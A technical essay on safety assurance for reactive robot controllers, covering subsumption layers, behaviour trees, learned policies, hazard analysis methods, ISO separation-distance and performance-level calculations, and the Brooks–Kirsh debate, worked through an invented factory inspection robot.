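# Assuring behaviour-based and learned reactive robot controllers in safety-critical use

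## What a reactive controller is and what assurance has to show

A reactive controller is a program that turns a robot's current or very recent sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second, without searching over long plans. Engineers use such controllers for robots whose surroundings change faster than a planner can follow, such as a mobile robot in a corridor full of people, a rover on loose ground, or an arm closing on a moving part. Some are sets of small hand-written rules, and others are neural networks trained on data. Either kind can injure someone or wreck expensive equipment, so before the robot is put into use, somebody has to show that the risk is acceptable.

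A reactive controller repeatedly reads its sensors, computes a command from the readings and sends the command to the motors. It may keep a little memory, such as a timer or the last few obstacle positions. This sense-act approach developed in opposition to an older one with a much longer loop. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's controller into sensing, planning and execution systems. The sensing system built a model of the world, the planner searched the model for a course of action, and the execution system carried out the plan.

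The loop rate affects safety because the robot cannot respond to anything that happens between two readings until the second one. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and runs its loop 20 times a second travels 5 cm between commands. At 3 m/s and 10 loops a second, it travels 30 cm, and it needs further distance to brake.

### Layers that suppress one another

A behaviour is a small control rule with one purpose, such as stopping before an obstacle. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) stacked behaviours in layers and called the result the subsumption architecture. Each layer is made of small modules that send each other messages over fixed wires and share no memory. This mechanism does not depend on Brooks's wider objections to planning.

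The bottom layer, level 0, keeps the robot from touching things. A sonar module produces a map of the obstacles around the robot. If something lies dead ahead, a module called Collide sends a halt message to the module that drives the robot forward. Another module treats each obstacle as the source of a repulsive force and adds up the forces. When the sum becomes significant, a module called Runaway converts it into a command to turn and move away.

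Level 1 makes the robot wander. Its Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module treats that heading as an attracting force and adds it to the summed repulsive forces from level 0, producing a command that roughly follows the heading but steers around obstacles. Avoid sends this command along a wire to the input of the Turn module, which also receives Runaway's commands. Each message on that wire suppresses Runaway's messages, meaning that it blocks them for a fixed period and takes their place. Runaway keeps computing commands, and they take effect again if the period ends without another message from Avoid. Brooks counted this as a source of robustness, because a working lower layer stays in control when a higher layer fails to produce a result in time.

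The arrangement protects against a higher layer that sends nothing. It protects much less against one that sends wrong commands on time, because those commands replace the output of the layer that the engineers debugged first. In Brooks's design, Avoid can suppress the output of Runaway but not that of Collide, so the robot can still halt regardless of what Avoid sends. Brooks debugged level 0 thoroughly and then never altered it, but tests of level 0 alone cover only the case where Runaway controls the motors, and Avoid mostly controls them once level 1 is active.

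Layered designs differ in which layers take priority. In *Behaviour Based Robots*, a set of university lecture slides, Payne (2016) gives priority to the lower layers, using the example of a simulated Mars explorer in which obstacle avoidance takes priority over every other behaviour. An assessor has to find out which convention a given robot follows.

Brooks's physical robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything. He added that the people moving around it had taken care to go slowly, and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. The trial is respectable evidence for the architecture, but it was too short and its conditions too favourable to be strong evidence of safety.

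### How a behaviour tree runs

Game developers devised behaviour trees to control characters, and roboticists later adopted them. Nav2, a popular navigation package for mobile robots, uses them. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) is the standard account. The root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick at a fixed frequency. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent.

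A small example needs only four kinds of node. A Condition checks a fact and returns Success or Failure. An Action performs a task and returns Running while the task is under way. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, and returns that result. It returns Success only if every child succeeds. A Fallback also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first one that returns Success or Running, and it returns Failure only if every child fails.

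For example, a behaviour tree might have a Sequence at its root with three children. The first is a Fallback containing the condition "battery over 20%" and, as the alternative, the action "recharge". The second is the condition "path clear", and the third is the action "drive". If the battery is at 60% and nothing is in the way, the tick goes from the root to the Fallback and then to the battery condition. That condition returns Success, so the Fallback returns Success without ticking "recharge". The Sequence then ticks "path clear", which also returns Success, and "drive", which sends its command to the motors and returns Running. The root returns Running, which ends the tick. If a person then steps in front of the robot, "path clear" returns Failure on the next tick, and the Sequence does not tick "drive".

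| Situation | Battery over 20% | Recharge | Path clear | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% charge, clear path | Success | no tick | Success | Running |
| 60% charge, person ahead | Success | no tick | Failure | no tick |
| 15% charge, person ahead | Failure | Running | no tick | no tick |

The last row shows a fault. When the battery is low, every tick stops at "recharge", so the "path clear" check never runs, even while the robot is driving to the charger. Putting that check first in the Sequence fixes the fault.

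Choosing the wrong Sequence type from the software library can cause a second problem. In Colledanchise and Ögren's formulation, a Sequence starts again from its first child at every tick. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, calls this type ReactiveSequence and distinguishes it from a plain Sequence, which resumes at whichever child was last running. If the programmer picks the plain type, the example tree checks the path once and then drives without checking again until the drive action ends. Ingrand also notes that the usual specifications don't define much of how the leaves behave. In the second row of the table, for instance, the robot stops only if the code that aborts "drive" also sets the motor speed to zero, which the drawing of the tree does not guarantee.

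### Learned policies

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation o to a command u = π(o; θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. It has none of the layers or nodes that can be traced in a behaviour-based controller. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial, mostly in a simulator, and a reward function scores each step. The training algorithm adjusts θ to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning, a human operator or an existing controller supplies recorded pairs of observations and commands, and the algorithm adjusts θ until the network's outputs are close to the recorded commands, for example by minimising Σ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − uᵢ‖². Both methods address safety indirectly, through a collision penalty in the reward or through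 the care of the person giving the demonstrations. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the policy runs in the same sense-act loop as any other reactive controller.

### Why these controllers are hard to assure

Combining behaviours can make a robot act in ways that no single behaviour would. In a benign example from Payne's slides, one behaviour drives a robot forward with a slight bias to the right and another avoids obstacles. Together they make the robot follow a wall, although neither contains a rule about walls. Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON*, count such emergence among the advantages of behaviour-based control, but also give it as the reason the whole system is hard to predict.

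On RAVON, a four-wheeled off-road robot, safe stopping depends on a connection between behaviours. The controller combines competing behaviours by averaging their outputs, u = Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where uⱼ is the output of behaviour j and aⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how active that behaviour is. If the higher layers output 2 m/s and a stop behaviour outputs 0 m/s, both with activity 1, the average is 1 m/s and the vehicle drives into the obstacle at half speed. The designers prevented this by making an active stop behaviour also inhibit the component above it, which multiplies that component's activity by (1 − i), where i is the strength of the inhibition. At full inhibition, the 2 m/s command has zero weight and the vehicle stops. Someone who examined only the stop behaviour would find it correct even if the inhibition link were missing.

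Other interactions keep the robot from completing its task. The battery rule in the example tree has this flaw, as Colledanchise and Ögren show with the same 20% threshold. The robot repeatedly charges to just over 20%, goes back to work, drops to 20% and returns to the charger. They fix this by having the robot charge until the battery is full. Brooks saw a robot stall when a sonar error placed its goal behind a wall. The attraction to the goal and the repulsion from the wall nearly cancelled, so Avoid issued no heading, and the robot sat still until another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal.

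The second difficulty is that learned policies have no readable rules. RAVON's behaviour against rolling over is a single rule that proposes a speed of zero if the roll angle exceeds a threshold. An engineer can read that rule, dispute the threshold and change it. In a trained network, no particular weight holds the threshold, and there may be no fixed threshold at all, since the angle at which the robot slows can depend on every other input. Engineers therefore cannot review a learned policy by reading it, and have to rely more on testing and mathematical analysis. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that tests and simulation alone cannot establish that an autonomous robot is correct or supply enough evidence to certify it. They give this as the reason for their survey of proof methods.

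### Verification, validation, certification and assurance

Assurance involves both verification and validation, and confusing them leads to claims that the evidence does not support. NASA's *Product Verification*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, ties verification to the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation to "Was the right end product realized?" Verification compares the product with its written requirements by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation checks whether the product does what its users need in realistic conditions.

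A robot can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose it is required to halt when its laser scanner measures an obstacle closer than 1 m, and tests with cardboard boxes verify that it does. In the plant, it then drives into the forks of a parked lift truck because they lie below the plane of the laser. The robot met the requirement, but the requirement was wrong because it covered only obstacles the scanner could detect.

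NASA uses "certification" to mean an audit in which the developer gives the body of evidence to an authority, which decides whether the design may go into use. The authority and the standards it applies depend on the industry. Assurance is the broadest of the four terms. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance is therefore relative to a claim, and under the standard a claim must specify a property, limits on its value, limits on the uncertainty, a duration and the conditions under which the claim holds. "The robot is safe" meets none of these requirements. An acceptable claim might be that the robot's speed is zero whenever an obstacle is nearer than the stop distance, with no more than a stated number of failures per hour,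 for two years of service, on dry level floors at speeds up to 1 m/s. An assurance case sets out the argument and evidence for such a claim, and a safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety.

### Safety and liveness

Claims about behaviour over time are either safety properties, which require that something harmful never happens, or liveness properties, which require that something useful eventually does. Proetzsch and colleagues write these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. AG φ means that φ holds at every moment of every possible run. For liveness they give EF φ, which means that at least one possible run reaches φ. A customer would usually prefer the stronger AF φ, which means that every run reaches φ.

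The two classes differ in whether a finite log can disprove them. A single log entry showing the robot moving inside its stop distance disproves the safety property. No finite log can disprove "the robot eventually reaches the charger", because the robot might still arrive after the log ends. Engineers therefore tend to add a deadline, such as ten minutes, so that the requirement can fail at a definite moment.

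A robot that never moves satisfies the stop-distance property, because its speed is zero whenever an obstacle is near, but it also never reaches the charger or any other destination. Brooks built a robot that came close to this. Under level 0 alone, it found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. For RAVON, Proetzsch and colleagues excluded this trivial solution by also specifying that the output speed must equal the speed the higher layers request when no obstacle is near and the vehicle's inclination is tolerable. A controller that always outputs zero violates this requirement the first time the higher layers request movement under those conditions. The requirement still does not guarantee that the vehicle gets anywhere, since the higher layers may request zero speed.

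### Which harms count

What counts as harmful and how much stopping helps both depend on where the robot works. On a factory floor, the main concern is injury to people. A moving arm can strike a worker or crush one against a fixture, and a gripper can drop a heavy part. Stopping is usually safe there, but an arm that stops while pressing someone against a machine continues to press on them.

On rough ground the vehicle itself becomes a hazard. RAVON weighs 400 kg and reaches 3 m/s, which gives it a kinetic energy of 1,800 joules, the same as after a fall of about 46 cm. It can climb slopes of 45 degrees, so its controller has to monitor roll and pitch as well as obstacles, because the robot can tip over even when no obstacle is nearby. Stopping is less effective on a slope, where a halted vehicle may slide. The robot can also be lost if its battery runs out far from the charger.

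In orbit, there are often no people within a robot's reach, so the harm it can do is to spacecraft. A clumsy contact can set a satellite tumbling or break off fragments that endanger other satellites, and repair is seldom possible. Cutting the thrusters does not stop a free-flying robot, because there is no ground or friction to slow it. If it shuts down while approaching a satellite at 5 cm/s, it will still be moving at about 5 cm/s relative to the satellite when it arrives.

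## Setting the operating envelope, the hazards and the target failure rate

Before anyone can judge whether a controller is safe enough, the developer has to define where the robot will work (its operating envelope) and identify the hazards there. The developer then turns each hazard into a safety property and gives each property a tolerable failure rate. A mistake at this stage is serious because all the later proofs and tests assume that the envelope and the properties are correct.

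### The inspection robot and its envelope

The operating envelope is the stated range of places, speeds, loads, weather and people that the safety claim covers. From here on, the worked example is an invented robot that drives around a factory at up to 2 m/s, photographing gauges. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects with an error of up to 0.1 m, and a reactive controller issues a new motor command every 0.1 s. A separate safety system can override the controller and apply a brake that slows the robot at 2 m/s². The brake begins to act at most 0.3 s after an obstacle is detected.

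The operating envelope for this robot is a dry, level indoor floor with aisles wide enough for a person to step aside, used by adult staff who know the robot and walk rather than run. Each condition supports a number in the safety argument. For example, the braking figure holds only on a dry floor.

To stop before a fixed obstacle, the robot needs room for the distance it covers before the brake acts, the braking distance and the sensing error. With speed v, delay t, braking a and error e, that is

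vt + v²/(2a) + e = 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) + 0.1 = 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.7 m.

At 1 m/s the same formula gives 0.65 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The calculation assumes that the safety system doesn't wait for the controller. Waiting for the next control cycle could add another 0.2 m at top speed.

### Three ways to look for hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of designers, users and a HAZOP specialist meets to apply a list of guide words, such as NO, MORE, LESS, BEFORE and AFTER, to each intended action of the system. For each deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and any new safety requirement. *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control* (Kiekbusch, 2016) describes a HAZOP of MIRAS, a robotic walking aid that helps patients stand up. The analysts asked what would happen if the battery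 were too low for the lift, concluded that the patient could fall, and added a requirement to the design.

For the inspection robot's action "brake when an obstacle is too close", the guide word NO corresponds to a failed brake, and AFTER to a brake that acts later than 0.3 s. LESS corresponds to weak braking, which is easier to overlook. On a freshly washed floor, the brake may manage only 1 m/s², which doubles the braking distance to 2.0 m and increases the total stopping distance from 1.7 m to 2.7 m. HAZOP is good at finding such conditions, but it can only examine actions that someone has listed. Kiekbusch also points out that HAZOP does not cover the internal structure of the control software.

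Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst asks what could cause it and joins the causes with AND and OR gates, continuing down to basic events that need no further explanation. For independent events A and B, an AND gate gives the probability P(A)P(B), and an OR gate gives P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, all of which are needed to cause it. If the group has only one event, that event is a single point of failure.

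In a fault tree for "the inspection robot hits a person", the collision happens only if the controller's slow-down behaviour and the safety brake both fail. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 encounters, for unrelated reasons. The AND gate then gives a collision rate of one in a million encounters. Now suppose both depend on the same laser scanner, which misses a person once in 10,000 encounters. A scanner miss is then a cut set by itself, and the collision rate rises about a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. The safety brake therefore needs its own scanner.

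Kiekbusch built a fault tree for the off-road robot RAVON, with a collision as the top event. Every cut set included a failure of the bumper, which can interrupt the robot's safety chain even when the software gives a wrong command. Three slow-down behaviours, for the left, centre and right of the vehicle's front, all read one 2D laser scanner. Kiekbusch joined them with an AND gate, reasoning that all three cover the front and so all three must be wrong before the robot crashes. This may be too optimistic, because one faulty behaviour is enough if an obstacle appears only in its sector, and a faulty scanner can make all three wrong at once. The analysis was purely qualitative because much of RAVON's hardware was custom-built and its failure rates could only have been estimated.

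System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is used to find ways an accident can happen even when no component fails. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out its four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that lead to a loss. A control action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.

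The inspection robot can hit someone if a stop ends too soon. For example, a worker walks up to the gauge that the robot is photographing, and the stop behaviour halts the robot until the area ahead is clear. When the worker steps to one side, the stop behaviour releases the robot and another behaviour turns it to face the gauge. The robot's rear corner swings round and hits the worker's leg. Both behaviours worked as designed, so a fault tree made up only of component failures would have no basic event for this accident. Preventing it requires a constraint on the two behaviours together, so that the robot moves again only when the whole area its next movement would sweep is clear.

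### From a hazard to a distance

The 1.7 m margin protects a shelf but not a person walking towards the robot. At top speed, the robot takes 0.3 s to begin braking and another 1.0 s to stop, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m before it stops. Adding this to 1.7 m gives 3.78 m, or about 3.8 m. The safety property is then that the robot starts a safety stop whenever it is travelling at top speed and a person is nearer than 3.8 m.

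Current standards use almost the same sum. ISO 13855 governs how far protective sensors must be from a hazard, and BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) lists a "dynamic" distance for mobile applications among the changes in the latest edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as S = KT + D_DS + S_M + Z.

| Term | Meaning | Inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
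| KT | Walking speed multiplied by total stopping time | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| S_M | Distance the machine travels while stopping | 2 × 1.3 − ½ × 2 × 1.0² = 1.60 m |
| Z | Supplement for effects such as measurement error | 0.10 m |
| D_DS | Allowance for reaching past the sensor's detection zone | Depends on the sensor and its mounting |

The first three terms add up to 3.78 m, so the hand calculation leaves out only D_DS. The full formula for S_M also includes any acceleration before the brake acts, which is zero here because the robot is already at top speed. The older formula in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with people, has the same structure. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) divides that formula into human movement, robot reaction, robot braking, an intrusion allowance and two uncertainty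 margins. With the inspection robot's numbers, the older formula gives 3.78 m plus the intrusion allowance.

The inspection robot's distance depends heavily on the assumed human speed. That paper used 0.8 m/s for people working beside a robot arm, citing the size of the workspace. At that speed the inspection robot's distance would fall to 2.74 m, while a person running towards it at 3 m/s would raise it to 5.6 m. The envelope should therefore include the condition that staff walk, and an assessor should ask how the site enforces it.

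The stopping time can be just as uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The study therefore bases the separation distance on the worst stopping time measured, and reports that distance as a bounded value rather than a certified separation.

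A robot that moves more slowly can let people come closer. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the conventional speed limit for a robot at distance d from an approaching person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (at)² + 2a(d − C)) − at − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed and C is the smallest separation allowed. If C is the 0.1 m sensing error, the inspection robot may travel at 2 m/s when the person is 3.78 m away, at about 1.0 m/s at 2 m, and at 0.35 m/s at 1 m.

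Assuming that the person always keeps walking towards the robot makes the robot much slower. In a 15,000 s simulation, Parma and colleagues found that an arm obeying the conventional limit ran at an average of 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that also used the person's measured acceleration completed 994 laps, although it strayed badly from its planned path. If a developer makes the margin too cautious, the factory may switch the robot off.

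The specification of a safety function needs more than a distance. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, it must also state the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function applies, how often the machine will need it, the conditions for restarting, and which function has priority when two conflict. The response time runs until the machine reaches its safe state, so for the inspection robot it is 1.3 s rather than 0.3 s.

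### Choosing the tolerable failure rate

ISO 13849 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. BSI (2023) defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. The standard has five performance levels (PL). The last column of the table converts the hourly dangerous-failure rates into years of continuous running.

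| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

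These are rates of failure, not injury. A failed brake, for example, hurts someone only if a person is in the way before anyone discovers the fault. The rates are low for a single robot, but a thousand robots running continuously at the worst rate in PL d would have almost nine dangerous failures a year.

The required level depends on three judgements, which SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* defines as the severity of the injury (slight, or serious and normally irreversible), the exposure to the hazard (seldom or brief, or frequent or long), and the possibility of avoiding it (possible under specific conditions, or scarcely possible). *ISO 13849-1:2023*, an online summary of the standard, lists the eight combinations. The level starts at PL a and rises by two if the injury could be serious, by one if exposure is frequent or long, and by one if avoidance is scarcely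 possible.

A heavy robot moving at 2 m/s can injure someone permanently, so the inspection robot needs at least PL c. Workers share its aisles throughout the day, which raises the requirement to PL d. The last judgement, whether people can avoid the robot, is open to argument. DGUV explains that the latest edition assesses avoidability by five factors, and that any one of three rules avoidance out: a hazard that arises too quickly, too little space to move away, or a hazard that people cannot perceive. The robot is visible and the aisles leave room to step aside, so the worked example uses PL d. An assessor could reasonably object that the robot moves faster than people walk and ask for PL e. That objection would be hard to reject if the factory later sent the robot down a narrow aisle.

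The target applies to the whole chain from scanner to brake, so the failure rates of its parts must be added together. Suppose that in ten million hours the scanner fails dangerously 2 times, the safety logic once and the brake 3 times. The total of 6 is within PL d. If the brake failed 8 times instead, the total would be 11 and the chain would be in PL c, even though each part would meet PL d separately.

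The standard offers no comparable method for the learned policy. DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Developers can instead assign the target failure rate to the separate safety brake, which is easier to analyse. This leaves open whether testing alone could ever demonstrate such a rate.

Some product standards used to set the required performance level (PL) in advance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, generally required PL d but allowed deviations based on a risk assessment. The 2025 edition sets the level for each function according to its risk, as SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines*. Neither approach settles the level for the inspection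 robot, because the 2025 edition excludes the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025).

### When the loss is the mission

ISO 10218-2 also excludes robots in outer space (Standards New Zealand, *ISO 10218-2:2025*, 2025). The three judgements would be of little use there anyway, because no worker is nearby to be exposed to the hazard or to step aside. The loss to avoid is the mission, so the target is a probability of mission success.

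Suppose a servicing robot must make 20 approaches to satellites over two years, and the project accepts a 1% chance that the robot's controller ends the mission. Dividing that 1% equally among the approaches allows each a failure probability of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If an approach lasts half an hour, the permitted rate is one failure per 1,000 hours, which is ten times the upper limit of PL a. Spread over the whole two years, the same 1% comes to about 6 in ten million per hour, which is in the PL d range. An hourly rate is therefore of little use here, because nearly all the risk falls within the ten hours of approaches.

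The effect of a needless stop also depends on the application. A factory loses production time. A spacecraft that abandons an approach has used propellant, and if it does so often enough, it fails the mission even without a collision. The target failure rate therefore has to cover failure to finish the task as well as collisions.

### How this step goes wrong

A robot that cannot detect when it has left its operating envelope may keep using a safety margin that no longer holds. The inspection robot's envelope requires a dry floor, but its laser scanner does not measure friction. On the freshly washed floor, the robot takes 2.3 s to stop from top speed and needs about 6.4 m of separation from an approaching person, but it continues to use the dry-floor distance of 3.8 m. The developer can base the margin on wet-floor braking, have the robot measure its deceleration during routine stops and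 slow down if it is too low, or make the cleaners responsible for keeping the robot out. The last option costs the least, but it is also the easiest to forget, especially on a night shift.

Hazard lists also tend to follow the software's structure, with one entry for each behaviour. Such a list would omit the worker struck by the turning robot, since neither behaviour is hazardous by itself. Checking every combination is impractical, because RAVON's control network has more than 400 components, which makes at least 79,800 pairs alone. It is more practical to start with the few commands that reach the motors and ask when each would be dangerous, whichever behaviours produced it. Kiekbusch's fault trees also help, because they include a "structural fault" event for wrong or missing connections between behaviours. This event appeared in many of RAVON's cut sets.

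Finally, a property may refer to something that no sensor on the robot can detect. An example is "Never drive fast towards a person". The scanner measures distances to surfaces, but it cannot tell whether a surface belongs to a person or detect anyone behind a shelf. The developer has to restate the property in terms of what the robot can measure. One solution is to treat every moving object as a person, and every edge that could hide someone as a place from which a person may step out. If the end of a shelf is 1.5 m away, the speed formula limits the inspection robot to about 0.7 m/s. The robot can check that rule from its scanner readings, but it must slow down at every blind corner, including the many with nobody behind them.

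## Choosing between simple behaviours and general reasoning

After fixing the operating envelope, the safety properties and the target failure rate, the developer decides how much the robot should reason. General reasoning means planning or inference over a model of the world or over language. A robot that reasons can do more but is harder to check. Researchers debated this choice around 1990, mostly as a question about the nature of intelligence, but many of their arguments are also relevant to assurance.

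### The case for doing without a world model

Brooks held that a robot does better to reread its sensors than to maintain a stored model of its surroundings. In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989) applied this idea to planetary exploration and proposed sending large numbers of rovers weighing 1 to 2 kg each. One of their reasons was that a robot with no stored model cannot act on an outdated one.

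Brooks and Flynn's can-collecting robot, Herbert, relied heavily on simple behaviours. Its arm reaches out when the arm's behaviours detect that the robot has stopped, and its hand closes when something breaks an infrared beam between the fingers. The arm and the hand exchange no messages. Herbert will therefore take a can that a person holds out to it, which Brooks and Flynn counted as an advantage. The hand would also close on a person's finger, so a hazard analysis would have to consider everything that could break the beam.

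Brooks and Flynn also argued that simplicity makes a robot more reliable, and their controllers were small. The control program of Squirt, a robot slightly larger than a cubic inch, took up 1,300 bytes. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each ran three layers of behaviour on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Each car had four on/off sensors, which gives 16 possible combinations of readings. An engineer could list them all on one page, although including the controller's timers and internal states would make the list longer.

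A controller built from simple parts can still have far too many states to test one by one. The six-legged robot Genghis had 57 small state machines, 48 of which were six copies of the same eight-machine leg controller. The copying reduces the amount of code to review, but even if each machine had only two states, the robot as a whole would have 2⁵⁷ combinations of states, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

The main argument for sending many rovers is redundancy. If each rover has a 70% chance of success and the mission needs only one of ten to succeed, the mission fails with probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. This assumes that the rovers fail independently, but identical software could strand all ten in the same kind of gully. Redundancy also does not prevent injuries, since ten robots in a factory have ten times as many opportunities to hit someone as one robot.

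### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks's essay "Intelligence without Representation" with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, published in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh accepted that robots could do a surprising amount without reasoning, and used jigsaw puzzles to explain why. A player doesn't need to look ahead, because the gap and the piece are enough to show whether the piece fits, and a correct piece never has to come out again to make room for another.

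Simple behaviours suit a task only if the robot can perceive the cues it needs from where it is and no move in the task has irreversibly bad results. Kirsh listed activities that fall outside these limits, including those that depend on predicting what other agents will do or that involve events beyond the range of the sensors. The inspection robot faces both problems at every blind corner, because it has to allow for a person it cannot yet detect.

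A reactive controller can depend on an unstated operating envelope. In one of Kirsh's examples, a robot might recognise doors by just two features, a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the correct arrangement. This works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. Both conditions belong in the written envelope, because the robot does not check either.

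Kirsh also pointed out that Brooks's approach assumes a benign world, in which a robot that makes a bad move can continue from its new position or go back. That assumption is reasonable for a robot wandering around a laboratory, but not for one that could hit and injure a person, because the robot cannot undo the injury.

Kirsh's reply does not weaken the case for reactive collision avoidance, since he placed avoiding collisions among the highly reactive activities, along with walking and juggling. He did object to the claim that reasoning is too slow for most actions, noting that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in hundreds of milliseconds. This is a fair answer to a claim about typical speed, but a safety function has to meet its deadline every time.

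### A reactive robot in a dead end

Suppose the inspection robot is heading for a gauge, and stacked pallets in its way form a U, 2 m wide and 3 m deep, open towards the robot. The robot steers as Brooks's robots did, by adding an attraction towards the goal to repulsions from obstacles. The attraction has a constant strength of 1, and each wall of the U repels the robot with strength 0.25/d², where d is its distance from the wall in metres.

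As the robot drives up the middle of the U, the repulsions from the two side walls cancel out. The back wall's repulsion is 0.03 at the entrance but rises to 0.25/0.5² = 1 at half a metre from the wall, where it balances the attraction and the robot stops. If the robot drifts 0.2 m to the left, the left wall repels it with a strength of 0.39 and the right wall with 0.17, which pushes it back to the middle. To escape, it would have to drive 2.5 m directly away from its goal, and no behaviour produces that command. A single post would not trap the robot, because any sideways drift would turn the repulsion sideways and push the robot around the post.

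Random wandering might free the robot, but on Brooks's robot Allen, the layer that heads for distant places suppresses the wandering layer while the robot has a goal. A developer could instead add a timer that makes the robot follow a wall for 10 m after 20 s without progress. This would work in the U but not in a dead-end aisle 15 m long, where the robot would turn back before it reached the open end. Kirsh argued more generally that the same failure can need different remedies in different situations, and that a reactive robot has only a few to try.

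The trapped robot violates no safety property. In a factory the result is a missing photograph, but on a rover the same fault could end the mission.

### A planner with an old map

A planner with a correct map would send the robot around the pallets from the start. But if the map dates from last night and someone has since parked a lift truck in the aisle, a robot that follows its plan without checking its sensors will drive into the truck.

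Updating the map before every plan reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the world can change while the planner is working. If a plan takes 2 s to compute, the robot travels 4 m at top speed in that time, and a person walking towards it covers another 3.2 m. If the robot could stop for people only by making a new plan, the separation distance would have to increase from 3.8 m to 11 m.

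Gat describes another failure, in which one step of a plan has an unexpected result and the robot carries out the later steps in the wrong place. Suppose the plan is to drive 10 m and turn left. If the wheels slip and the robot covers only 9 m, it turns into the shelving. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because someone has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop.

Gat attributes these failures to stored information that no longer matches the world. Removing all stored information causes a different problem because sensors are unreliable. A wall can disappear from a sonar reading when the sound bounces off at an angle, and a robot with no memory may then drive into the wall. Gat's solution is a short memory that expires after a fixed time, which limits how long any error in it can last. For the inspection robot, the memory of an obstacle should last at least 1.3 s, the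 time the robot needs to stop from top speed. Gat's rule for maps and plans is that they may guide a robot's actions but should not control them directly (Gat, 1993, *On the Role of Stored Internal State*).

### What an assessor can check

The table compares the options on the points that matter most for assurance.

| | Hand-written behaviours | Planner with a map | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
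| Number of states | Few in each behaviour, many in combination | Grows with the map and the length of the task | Too many possible inputs to list |
| Worst-case response time | Short and fixed | Often long and hard to bound | Short and fixed |
| Readability | Rules are readable, interactions less so | Plans are readable | Weights are not readable |
| Outside the envelope | Often wrong, but an engineer can work out how | Produces plans that fit the wrong map | Hard to predict |
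| Tasks achievable | Local tasks, such as avoiding and following | Tasks that need looking ahead | Skills that are hard to write as rules |

A planner's response time depends on what it plans. If the map divides the 50 m by 40 m factory floor into 10 cm squares, it has 200,000 squares, and a route search that examines each one at most once has a definite time limit. Choosing the order in which to visit 12 gauges is much harder, because there are 479 million possible orders, and 6.2 billion with a thirteenth gauge. Good algorithms can skip most of them, but a safety argument must be based on a time limit that holds in the worst case.

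Hand-written behaviours have an advantage outside the envelope because engineers can predict their errors. An engineer who reads that the inspection robot stops for people at 3.8 m can calculate that this is too late on a wet floor. For a learned policy, the engineer would have to run the network on wet-floor data, and the result might not hold for a slightly different scan.

### Reactive does not mean simple

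Brooks's controllers were both reactive and small, but a learned policy can be reactive without being simple. For example, a modest network might take 360 distances from a laser scanner, pass them through two layers of 256 units each, and output a speed and a turning rate. It would have 158,722 adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up almost 500 times as much memory as Squirt's entire control program.

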